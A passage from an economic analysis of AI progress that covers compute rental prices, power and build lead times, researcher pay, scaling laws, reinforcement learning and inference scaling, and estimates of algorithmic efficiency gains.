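The exact level of rental prices is uncertain. In mid-October 2026, an index of actual transactions put the H100 at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). Sarı's medians also shift when providers add or drop models, and the newest group now includes some very expensive ones. But every measure of rental prices for recent chips rose, and by late November the B200 cost $9.52 an hour (EconoTimes, *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%*, 2026).

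A million dollars rents an H100 for about 588,000 hours at $1.70 an hour, but only about 426,000 hours at $2.35, or 28% fewer. The extra money for a chip that is already running goes to its owner and adds no computing power. The big labs book large clusters for four or five years, which protects them from later price increases, although Anthropic also paid a premium in 2026 for capacity at short notice. Smaller buyers have less protection. When SemiAnalysis looked for just 64 GPUs of the H100's generation, half the providers it asked had none.

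### Electricity and sites

OpenAI's computing power grew fourfold each year in 2024 and 2025. Chips that do more per watt contributed a factor of only about 1.3 to that yearly growth, and sites with more electricity contributed the other factor of three.

The world's AI data centres now have power capacity comparable to New York State's peak demand, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Adding capacity requires grid connections and power stations, and more money does little to speed up either. In China, where rental prices also rose in 2026, SMM's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000* calls power infrastructure a key constraint. Liquid-cooled equipment cabinets that draw 20 kilowatts are replacing ones that drew 7 to 10, and grid construction cannot speed up to match.

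In October 2026 Microsoft cut its capital expenditure forecast for the year from $175 billion to $170 billion. It spent $45.2 billion in the third quarter instead of the planned $50 billion because outside suppliers of rented GPU capacity delivered late. Mint's *Strategic shift or temporary delay?* suggests that the delay may reflect wider problems, including electricity shortages and local opposition to data centres. Microsoft cited only the late deliveries and expects the capacity in the first half of 2027.

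The cut is easy to exaggerate because Microsoft's forecast was $190 billion in the spring. CNA's *Microsoft says cash will keep flowing from AI, shares rise* explains that the earlier drop to $175 billion came from a change in how the company accounts for data-centre leases, while its spending plans stayed the same. Late capacity accounts for $5 billion, or about 3% of the year's total. This evidence is modest, but it shows a company with money and eager customers failing to get computing power on time.

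A delay moves computing power from one year into the next, but a cancellation removes it unless the chips go to another site. SemiAnalysis doesn't say how many installations operators abandoned in early 2026, and it gives the cause as the price of servers, not a lack of electricity.

### Lead times

The time between planning a new AI model and releasing it depends on how much compute the developer needs. A lab can rent a few hundred GPUs within days, but one that needs a million has to wait for a new data centre to be built, and at a still larger scale for a new chip factory. Epoch AI estimates the delay at each stage.

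| What holds the lab up | Investment in compute | Lead time in years |
|---|---|---|
| Renting GPUs | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Buying GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | about 0.5 |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 |
| Building a very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 |
| Upgrading a chip factory substantially | $30 billion | 2 |
| Building a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 |

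Each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the time needed to build it. Epoch AI argues that this will slow investment. Nobody knows what a thousand times more compute would earn, so investors will pay for perhaps ten times more and see how the resulting products sell before deciding on the next increase. Longer build times delay each of these decisions. At the 2025 growth rate, a lab with $15 billion of compute would have a trillion dollars' worth by about 2030. Epoch AI estimates that longer build times would push that to about 2035, though it concedes that the effect could be half as large.

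Determined companies can beat these averages. xAI finished its first Colossus data centre, with more than 100,000 GPUs, in 122 days, but Meta's Hyperion will take four or five years.

Investors have also been less cautious than the argument assumes. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had promised $924 billion in future purchases, Fitzgerald reports, plus $152 billion in leases that had not yet started and other obligations. Microsoft had signed data-centre leases worth $329 billion that had not begun by the summer. Anthropic must pay for much of its contracted capacity even if it doesn't use it, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. These companies have placed orders years ahead without waiting to see what their previous investments earned. That weakens the case for a slowdown caused by hesitant investors, but the physical delays remain. Equipment for a chip factory still takes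 12 to 18 months to arrive, and then more time to install and get working well.

A single lab can avoid the wait by taking over existing capacity. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of the Colossus 1 data centre, which has the computing power of about 300,000 H100 chips, and part of its successor, for up to $15 billion a year. The deal gave Anthropic more computing power but did not add to the world's supply. A single lab can therefore turn money into computing power much faster than the industry as a whole can.

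### Researchers

Economists raised the same concern about researchers long before the AI boom. Most research spending goes on pay, and the number of trained scientists changes slowly. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, argued that when the US government funds more research, employers therefore compete for much the same people and part of the money goes into higher salaries. In US survey data on scientists' earnings, Goolsbee found that government research spending raised pay significantly, most of all in fields tied to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Postrel, in *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, notes that mining and civil engineers, who did little defence work, had no such pay rises, which makes it less likely that engineers' pay was rising everywhere.

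Goolsbee therefore concluded that conventional estimates of what research funding achieves may be 30 to 50% too high. A programme that seems to have added 10% to research effort would have added only about 7 or 8%. Firms without government money also have to match the higher salaries, so public funding partly displaces private research.

The size of the effect depends on the elasticity of supply, η: the percentage by which the number of researchers rises when pay rises by 1%. Spending on researchers is pay multiplied by numbers, so the share of extra spending that goes to additional people is

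η / (1 + η)

With an elasticity of 1, half of the extra money hires people and half raises pay. *Defensive Hiring* gives a much lower estimate, based on US patents from 1970 to 2019. When the average market value of patents in a field rose by 1%, only 0.14% more inventors applied for patents there. The response also weakened over time, from 0.17% before 1996 to 0.07% afterwards. If researchers responded to pay in the same way as the 0.14% average, a 10% larger salary budget would bring about 1.2% more researchers. This is an illustration and not a forecast for AI labs, because a patent's value is not a salary and patenting in a field is only a rough sign of where people choose to work.

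AI pay since 2025 fits Goolsbee's argument well. OpenAI's stock awards averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, about 34 times the average at 18 other technology firms in the year before they went public, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited in Wilkins' *Your Jaw Will Hit the Floor When You Find Out How Much*. For roughly 4,000 employees, that comes to about $6 billion. Stock awards use little cash, so they don't directly take money from chips, but they reduce investors' share of the company. OpenAI also pays salaries, and Dagens' *OpenAI salaries revealed* lists base pay of up to $685,000 for research scientists.

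Pay has risen for ordinary researchers too. Wallstreetcn's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂* quotes an engineer at a large Chinese technology company who says the minimum an ordinary AI researcher there would accept doubled within twelve months, from about 1 million yuan a year to 2 million (roughly $280,000). If that holds generally, a Chinese lab that doubled its salary budget could employ only as many researchers as before. The evidence is anecdotal, and accounts of top pay differ widely. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) gives 20 million yuan as the peak, while Wallstreetcn reports a few packages above 100 million. A recruiter told Wallstreetcn that about 200 people in China can lead large-scale pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a model.

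Hiring can achieve little when AI labs all recruit from the same pool, because much of one lab's growth is another lab's loss. Meta reportedly made offers of up to $100 million in 2025, though it denies that anyone received a signing bonus of that size. *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (宁明亮, 2026) cites a count by People in AI that Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785. A lab that people want to join can still grow very fast. Anthropic's research staff grew by about 150% over a year, according to the same source. Its revenue of $6.6 million per employee, reported in Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, implies an average of about 5,300 employees in the latest twelve months, compared with about 2,000 in the twelve months before.

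Such pay can still make sense for the employer. 宁明亮 argues that companies pay good researchers for the losses they prevent, since a failed training run on tens of thousands of chips can waste more than the combined salaries of many researchers. That would explain why pay rises with compute budgets. It would also mean pay could fall quickly if something other than expertise became the scarcest input.

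Goolsbee's argument needs adjusting for AI because pay was most of the cost of research in his data, whereas compute is most of an AI company's. If salaries are a quarter of a lab's budget and all of them double, the lab needs only 25% more money to do the same work. Higher chip prices probably absorb more of the extra funding than higher salaries do. Chip supply is also slow to respond, and higher spending raises the income of memory makers and chip owners. The displacement Goolsbee described also has a counterpart in the chip market. In April 2026 Microsoft expected higher memory prices to make PCs more expensive and shrink the PC market, taking about six percentage points off its revenue from Windows sales to PC makers in the following quarter.

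### How quickly supply grows

Recent spending has bought a great deal of extra computing power. When Epoch AI measured the world's AI computing capacity in January 2026, it was doubling every seven months, or growing about 3.3-fold a year. Rental prices still rose in 2026 because demand grew even faster than supply.

High prices also bring in new supply, though after a delay, as with TSMC's packaging capacity. Few companies make HBM today, but TechInsights' *AI Supercomputers and the HBM4 Rollout* says new producers are emerging. It predicts that difficult packaging techniques and materials will limit how fast they can expand. Older chips also stay in use longer. SemiAnalysis found customers renewing H100 contracts at the rates they had agreed two or three years earlier, some through 2028. Most observers had expected newer chips to make the H100 much cheaper.

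The supply of researchers responds more slowly to funding. Dugoua (2025) observes in *How DOEs Government Funding Fuel Scientists* that most innovation policy subsidises firms on the assumption that their demand will draw more people into science. If that demand doesn't attract them, the subsidy mainly raises pay, and helping more people train as researchers may be the most direct remedy. Their training takes years, and only a few companies have enough chips to teach the scarcest skill in AI, which is experience with very large model-training runs.

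Some of that experience spreads when researchers change jobs. Wallstreetcn reports that Zhou Chang, who had led Alibaba's work on models that handle images and video as well as text, moved to ByteDance in 2024 for a package worth tens of millions of yuan. He helped lay the foundation there for Seedance, ByteDance's successful video model. China had no more researchers after his move, but a second company had learned how to train such models.

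## From computing power to more capable models

More chips and researchers are worth paying for only if they lead to better models. Language models have improved with unusual regularity as compute has increased. Researchers describe this pattern with scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the compute and data used to train it.

### How a scaling law works

In pre-training, a language model learns to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the token that actually follows. The loss measures how bad the predictions are. It is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. If p rises from 1/8 to 1/4 for every token, the loss falls from 2.08 to 1.39.

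The best-known scaling law comes from a DeepMind team, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. Cunningham and colleagues still treat it as the basic model. Hoffmann's team trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula to the results:

loss = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The 1.69 remains however good the model is, because nobody can fully predict what someone will write next. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as it trains on more text. Both follow a power law, so multiplying N by ten divides the second term by 2.2, whatever the model's original size.

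Training a model with N parameters on D tokens of text takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so a lab with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and more text. In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan recommended using ten times the compute to train a model 5.5 times as large on 1.8 times as much text. In 2022, a DeepMind team led by Jordan Hoffmann found that model size and the amount of text should instead both grow by a factor of about 3.2.

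DeepMind tested this with a model called Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its earlier model, Gopher, used about the same compute but divided it differently, with 280 billion parameters and only 300 billion tokens. The formula gives Chinchilla a loss of 1.94 and Gopher 1.99. Chinchilla also scored over 7 percentage points higher than Gopher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

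If a lab keeps model size and training text in balance, the two exponents combine into a single exponent for compute of 0.34 × 0.28 ÷ (0.34 + 0.28), or about 0.15. Ten times more compute then removes about 30% of the avoidable loss, the part above 1.69. If the avoidable loss starts at 0.25, the first tenfold increase cuts it to about 0.18 and the next to about 0.12. The second increase takes ten times as much added compute as the first and reduces the loss by less.

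*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) lists power laws for image classification and image generation similar to those for language models.

### From loss to capability

A loss of 1.94 instead of 1.99 tells a customer very little. To connect compute with ability, Ho and colleagues plotted the capability scores behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) against the logarithm of training compute and found roughly a straight line. Cunningham and colleagues put its slope at about 6.5:

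gain in ECI ≈ 6.5 × ln(multiple of compute)

Doubling compute adds 6.5 × ln 2, or about 4.5 points. Multiplying it by ten adds 6.5 × ln 10, or about 15 points, which is three quarters of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

| Growth in training compute each year | ECI points gained each year | Compute needed after three years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1× |
| 2-fold | 4.5 | 8× |
| 4-fold | 9 | 64× |
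| 10-fold | 15 | 1,000× |
| 16-fold | 18 | 4,096× |

As in the logarithmic relationship Altman described, exponential growth in compute produces steady gains. Doubling the pace from 9 points a year to 18 requires compute to grow 16-fold each year instead of fourfold. Unless chips get cheaper, spending has to grow as fast as compute.

The slope is uncertain because Cunningham and colleagues fitted it across many different models. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so some of the apparent effect of compute may come from the methods. Ho and colleagues tried to avoid this by comparing models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, since the models in a generation share one recipe. Converted to today's ECI scale, their slopes are roughly 3 to 5, so a tenfold increase in compute would add about 7 to 11 points.

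The gain from extra compute can vary widely, as it did across the Llama 3.1 models. Meta trained versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters on about 15 trillion tokens each, so their compute rises roughly in line with their size. Epoch AI scores them at 115.4, 125.5 and 129.0. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters took almost nine times as much compute and raised the score by 10 points, while going from 70 to 405 billion took almost six times as much and raised it by only 3.5. At a slope of 6.5, the gains would have been 14 and 11. Part of the shortfall may come from enlarging the model without adding text, which is a poor use of compute according to Hoffmann's formula. The scores also have margins of several points, and Ho and colleagues distrust their own Llama 3.1 estimate.

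The lower slopes better fit the progress of early frontier models. Training compute for notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. At a slope of 6.5, that growth should add 9 to 10.5 points a year even without better algorithms. But from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, the best models of the older type improved by only about 6 points a year. Either the compute used in frontier training runs grew more slowly than the long-run trend in those years, or each proportional increase in compute added fewer points than a slope of 6.5 implies.

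Anthropic's accounts allow a rough comparison of spending with capability gains. The company spent $433 million on compute in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and in the third quarter of 2026 it was spending at an annual rate of close to $40 billion, about 90 times as much. If training compute grew by the same factor, a slope of 6.5 implies a gain of about 29 points and a slope of 4 implies about 18. The actual gain from Claude 2 in July 2023 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 was 43 points. The remainder must have come from cheaper computing, better algorithms and new ways of using compute, some of which also cost money to develop.

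### The shrinking gains on MMLU

El Louadi (2025) argues in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that each dollar of research spending is producing less progress. By his figures, annual research and development spending rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on the MMLU benchmark fell from 16.1 percentage points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025.

The MMLU half of this comparison is a problem because scores can't exceed 100%. In the formula behind the ECI, scores follow an S-shaped curve. Suppose a model starts at 50% on a benchmark with a slope of 1, and its capability rises by one unit every year. Its scores will be 50%, 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. The yearly gain falls from 23 points to 3, although the model improves by the same amount each year. Leading models were already near 90% on MMLU by 2025. Mistakes in a benchmark's answer key can also keep the highest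 possible score below 100%.

The ECI includes harder tests, so it still shows improvement when easier tests no longer do. The best ECI score rose from 142.7 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 to 155.1 for GPT-5.2 Pro a year later. This 12-point gain came in the year with the smallest MMLU gain in El Louadi's data.

The spending figures have a different fault, because El Louadi took them mainly from PitchBook and CB Insights, which track investment in companies. The 2025 totals showed that investment is many times larger than what the leading labs spend on research. Correcting this would not weaken his point about rising costs, though. His figures grew about fivefold in five years, whereas Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's compute spending has been growing fourfold every year and OpenAI's threefold.

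Each further point of capability still costs more than the last, as a logarithmic law implies. El Louadi mainly disputes the idea that AI will soon improve itself without outside help, and he concludes that labs achieve capability gains by using massive resources. His conclusion supports a link between money and progress.

### The limited supply of text

Hoffmann's formula also predicts the effect of running out of training text. If DeepMind had trained a successor to Chinchilla with ten times more compute, increasing model size and text in balance would have lowered the loss by 0.072. With no new text, all the extra compute would have gone into a larger model, and the loss would have fallen by only 0.045. For the next tenfold increase, the loss would fall by 0.051 with enough new text and 0.021 with none. Extra compute always lowers the loss, but without new text it achieves a smaller and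 smaller fraction of the reduction possible with enough text.

Training could use up the supply of public text around 2028. In 2024, Meta was training on 15 trillion tokens, and researchers at Epoch AI estimated, with wide uncertainty, that the usable stock of public text written by people was about 300 trillion, or 20 times as much. Using all of it in balanced training would take 400 times more compute, which is about four years of growth at four- to fivefold a year.

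Researchers disagree about how far better methods can make up for limited training data. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Ho and others, who found that most improvements in algorithms let models learn more from the same data. They also cite an essay by Beren Millidge, who argues that most supposed progress in algorithms is really progress in data, such as better filtering of web pages. Filtering probably gives a one-time boost. For later stages of training, labs can pay people to make material such as programming tasks with automatic tests, and AI models increasingly help produce it. Money can therefore relieve some of the shortage, but Cunningham and colleagues found hardly any estimates of what labs spend on data, so outsiders can't say how much this costs.

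### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning lets labs use more compute without more human text. The model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Since 2024, starting with OpenAI's o1, labs have used it to produce reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering.

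Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured how performance responds to this kind of training. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on mathematics problems with checkable answers, and found that the share of problems solved follows an S-shaped curve:

gain so far = largest possible gain × 1 / (1 + (M/C)^B)

C is the compute used, M is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, the model makes half its possible gain at M, two thirds at twice M, 80% at four times M and 91% at ten times M. Any further compute can add at most the remaining 9%.

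The ceiling on a model's performance depends on the training method. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61% of problems solved. Many other popular changes only helped the model reach the same ceiling sooner. Some methods that did better in small runs had lower ceilings and did worse in large ones. A lab can therefore spend heavily on the wrong method and still fall behind, so it needs experiments to find the right one.

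Those experiments can be fairly cheap because the curves are predictable. Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and correctly predicted the next 50,000. The whole run would cost about $1 million at the late-2026 rental price of a B200 chip. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* reports that the best model size and training settings also change predictably with compute.

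Reinforcement learning at first used little computing power compared with pre-training. The Chinese lab DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours on it for R1-Zero, 3.75% of what pre-training had taken, so it could have used about 27 times as much before matching pre-training. OpenAI used more than ten times as much computing power on reinforcement learning for o3 as for o1. Epoch AI predicted in *How far can reasoning models scale* that such increases would soon reach the limit of total training compute, perhaps within a year. Growth in reinforcement learning compute would then slow to about fourfold a year, and progress might slow with it.

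The ECI shows no such slowdown so far. The best score rose at nearly 15 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and at the same rate from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Labs don't publish how much compute they use for reinforcement learning, so that compute may not have reached the limit by then, or other improvements may have made up for slower growth.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for a change of pace on four measures. On three of them, including the ECI and the time horizon, reasoning models brought a one-off jump followed by progress two to three times faster than before. Labs began using more reinforcement learning and more inference compute at about the same time, so these data cannot show how much each contributed. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration.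 WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, and labs have not trained them much for those conditions. There was also only a year of earlier data for comparison.

How far the skills transfer therefore matters to anyone funding AI in the hope of general progress. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two small models, one from Alibaba and one from Google, on 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other subjects one improved while the other got worse.

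They also compared how often the models solved a problem on the first attempt and within 1,024 attempts. After training, the models usually did better on the first attempt, but in mathematics they often solved fewer problems within 1,024. Training had made them rely on fewer approaches, with the average per question in Alibaba's model falling from 3.2 to 2.7. However, on a planning task that the untrained model rarely solved, success within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%. About one answer in eight after training also used an approach missing from the untrained model's 16 sample answers. The models were small and the training runs short by AI labs' standards, but the results show that extra reinforcement learning can make a model more reliable without expanding the range of problems it can solve.

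### Longer reasoning at inference

A lab can also improve answers by letting a finished model think for longer. When OpenAI introduced o1, the model's accuracy on a mathematics exam rose by the same amount each time the compute used per answer doubled, as *Scaling inference* describes. Training follows a similar pattern, but the cost of longer thinking recurs with every question.

Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* uses OpenAI's published results to compare reinforcement learning with longer reasoning at inference. To match the gain from 100 times more inference compute, a lab typically needs 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. Suppose a training run costs $1 million and an answer costs one cent. The lab could then get the same gain by spending $10 billion on training or $1 on each answer. Training is cheaper only if people ask more than about ten billion questions,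 so longer reasoning is far cheaper for a single hard research problem.

Ord expects increases of this size in training to become impractical soon. Most further gains from reasoning models would then require ever longer reasoning, which would make each use more expensive. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, accepts that the framing is useful but points out that there is little data on reinforcement learning and that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls fast.

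Results from later in 2026 support the reply on costs. In simulations for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the new model scored 72.6% on a test of computer use, taking about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol, released two months earlier, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. Time is only a rough guide to cost, since faster chips also shorten it. Hardware for running AI agents is improving too. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run them grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

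The ECI gives some idea of how much extra inference compute improves frontier models. OpenAI sells Pro versions of its models, which use more compute on each answer.

| Model | Standard version | Pro version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 150.3 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 153.3 | 155.1 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.5 | 158.6 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 161.7 | 3.0 |

Each difference is within the margin of error, but all four are in the same direction. At a slope of 6.5, GPT-5.5's three-point gain is about what 60% more training compute would produce. That is useful, but much smaller than the gain from a new generation of models.

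### Whether scaling is enough

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the lab Safe Superintelligence, made the best-known case against relying on scale in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, when companies could spend money on a known recipe and count on getting a better model. That recipe needs text, which is in finite supply. He did not believe that 100 times more scale would transform everything. Models do very well on tests but generalise much worse than people, and he thought that fixing this would take new ideas. He therefore saw the field returning to an age of research, this time with big computers.

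The history of reasoning models supports part of his argument, because a new training method produced a more capable model than a larger pre-training run did. GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's largest model when it came out in February 2025, and it scored 137.6 on the ECI. The much smaller o1-mini had come within a point of that score five months earlier, and the full o1 had already reached 142.7.

Progress has still been fast since the interview. The best ECI score rose from 153.1 in November 2025 to 162.5 in June 2026. None of the models Epoch AI scored over the next two months beat that record, although the trend implied a score of about 164.5 by mid-August. The gap was within the normal range of error, and by November two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, were at the top. Anyone who expected an early plateau based on Sutskever's remarks would have been wrong.

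His claim about generalisation is harder to dismiss. Epoch AI found the clearest acceleration in programming and mathematics, the areas best suited to reinforcement learning. In November 2026 it gave six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. High ECI scores therefore still overstate what a model can do in an ordinary job, and the index cannot show whether more compute is closing that gap.

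Sutskever's position also gives money a large role, since he expects the research itself to need big computers. If he is right, a lab should spend more of its next billion dollars on experiments and less on scaling up the current recipe.

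## From research effort to better algorithms

A lab spends money on research mostly to raise algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little training compute a model needs to reach a given level of performance. A method that halves the compute needed doubles efficiency. The lab can then train the same model at half the cost, or spend the savings on a better one. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so it rises when a lab uses more compute or finds better algorithms.

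Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 per year. How much of a gain like this extra money can buy depends on how research effort turns into ideas.

### The idea production function

Economists describe research with a formula that Charles Jones published in 1995. In AI it takes this form:

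new ideas per year = R^λ × A^(1−β)

R is research effort, which combines researchers, experimental compute and AI systems that do research. A is algorithmic efficiency, and "new ideas per year" means the amount by which A rises in a year. (The full formula also has a constant that sets the units.)

The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated effort. Doubling the effort yields twice as many ideas if λ is 1, but only 41% more if λ is 0.5, because some teams then test the same idea or wait for each other's results. Rival labs keep their methods secret, so they probably repeat a good deal of each other's work. AI systems doing research would face the same problem. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes a report by the economist Phil Trammell, who argues that even millions of virtual researchers would be limited by how well they could divide, coordinate and recombine the work.

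The exponent β (beta) describes how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, constant effort raises efficiency by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, constant effort adds the same amount every year, so efficiency might go from 1 to 2, 3 and 4 while its growth falls from 100% to 50% to 33%. One reason to expect β to be above 0 is that nobody can find the same idea twice. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples of easy gains that labs have already made by removing duplicated text from their training data and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training text.

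Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two colleagues looked for this effect across the economy in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). Their best-known case is Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. That pace held for decades, but by 2014 each doubling took about 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s. They found the same pattern in agriculture and drug development.

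### The return to research

Dividing both sides of the formula by A gives the growth rate of efficiency:

growth of A = R^λ / A^β

This rate stays constant only if R^λ and A^β grow equally fast, so λ times the growth of R must equal β times the growth of A. Rearranging gives the return to research:

return to research = growth of A / growth of R = λ / β

The growth rates are logarithmic, so a yearly tripling is ln 3, or about 1.1. The result is useful because outsiders can estimate two growth rates much more easily than λ and β. Doubling research effort eventually doubles efficiency if the return is 1 and quadruples it if the return is 2.

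Moore's law shows that a field can have a high return on research even when its ideas get harder to find. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times while research effort doubled about four times, so the return was roughly five doublings in transistors for each doubling of effort.

Suppose AI has a return of 1 and research effort triples every year. Efficiency then also triples every year. Now suppose extra funding doubles effort once, and effort keeps tripling from that higher level. When λ and β are both 1, the formula gives the following path.

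| Years after the doubling | Efficiency without it | Efficiency with it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 9 | 17 | 1.89 |
| 3 | 27 | 53 | 1.96 |

Efficiency grows fivefold in the first year instead of threefold, then 3.4-fold in the second and 3.1-fold in the third, so growth soon returns almost to its normal rate. Efficiency ends up twice as high as it would have been, a lead of seven to eight months at the normal pace. If λ and β are both 0.5, the return is still 1 and the final gain is the same, but it takes longer, with efficiency only 38% ahead after one year and 78% after three.

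So a one-off increase in funding makes later models arrive earlier by a fixed amount of time. As with compute, only permanently faster growth in effort makes progress permanently faster. The table also assumes that the whole field doubles its effort. A single lab that doubles its effort adds less to the published and leaked ideas that all the labs learn from.

### How fast algorithms improve

Most later work starts from an estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected the size, amount of training text and loss on standard test texts for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They then fitted a version of Hoffmann's scaling law in which each model has an "effective" size and an "effective" amount of data. Both grow by a constant percentage every year, even if the actual size and amount of data stay the same. If a 2022 model predicts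 text better than a 2018 model of the same size with the same data, the difference counts as algorithmic progress.

"Algorithmic progress in language models" estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is usually rounded to a threefold gain in efficiency a year. Over the same period, growth in compute improved performance more than better algorithms did.

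The method assumes that all labs have equally good software at any one time, although some clearly have better algorithms and data than others. Anson Ho, the paper's first author, concedes that this is a serious weakness in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that it could bias the result in either direction, and that true progress might be as much as nine times slower. The 2024 paper also covers only pre-training, so it leaves out the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models.

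Ho's best guess in 2026 was a tenfold gain a year, including post-training, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. Ho based this judgement on several conflicting studies. The paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gave sixfold by one method and 20-fold by another. In 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about fourfold, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

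The highest estimates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI risk. MIRI fitted a trend line to models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached some level of capability with less compute than any earlier model. The slope implies that algorithmic efficiency grows 16- to 60-fold a year. Such estimates rest on few models, and one unusual pair can distort them badly. For example, GPT-5 came out a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute, which would imply a gain of more than 200 million-fold a year if that rate continued.

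MIRI's figure also describes catch-up, meaning how little compute a lab needs to reach a level others have already reached. One method is distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger model's answers. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. The 3% figure excludes the compute used to train the larger model. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing capabilities, but it does little to help a leading lab surpass its own best model, so catch-up rates probably overstate how fast research advances the frontier.

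Even a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency is hard to reconcile with how models have changed. At that rate, efficiency would have risen about a million-fold in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024. Yet their designs are fairly similar. Ho thinks better training data explains much of the gap, as Millidge had argued. If so, labs can buy part of this progress directly. Surge AI, which sells training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion by August 2025.

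### Gains that depend on scale

Larger training runs may explain much of the remaining gap. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much each past innovation contributed. They trained small Transformers, the design behind almost all current language models, and removed or replaced one improvement at a time to see how much more compute the model then needed. Most improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. Their effects also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains gave a factor of 21.7, but all the improvements together gave only 7.9.

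Adding estimates from other studies for better data and other methods brought the total to about 76. The 2024 estimate implies a gain of 22,000 over the same years.

Most of this difference disappeared when Gundlach's team varied the amount of compute. They compared Transformers with LSTMs, the older design that Transformers began to replace in 2017. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a better one. Extrapolating this trend to the training budgets of 2023 gives a factor of 352. The better balance between model size and training text that DeepMind found in 2022 adds a factor of 3.7 at that scale.

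Measured on a logarithmic scale, these two innovations account for 88% of the total gain, which was 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. For a training run of 10^16 operations, which is tiny by modern standards, the gain over the whole period might have been only about 20-fold, less than chips improved in ten years under Moore's law.

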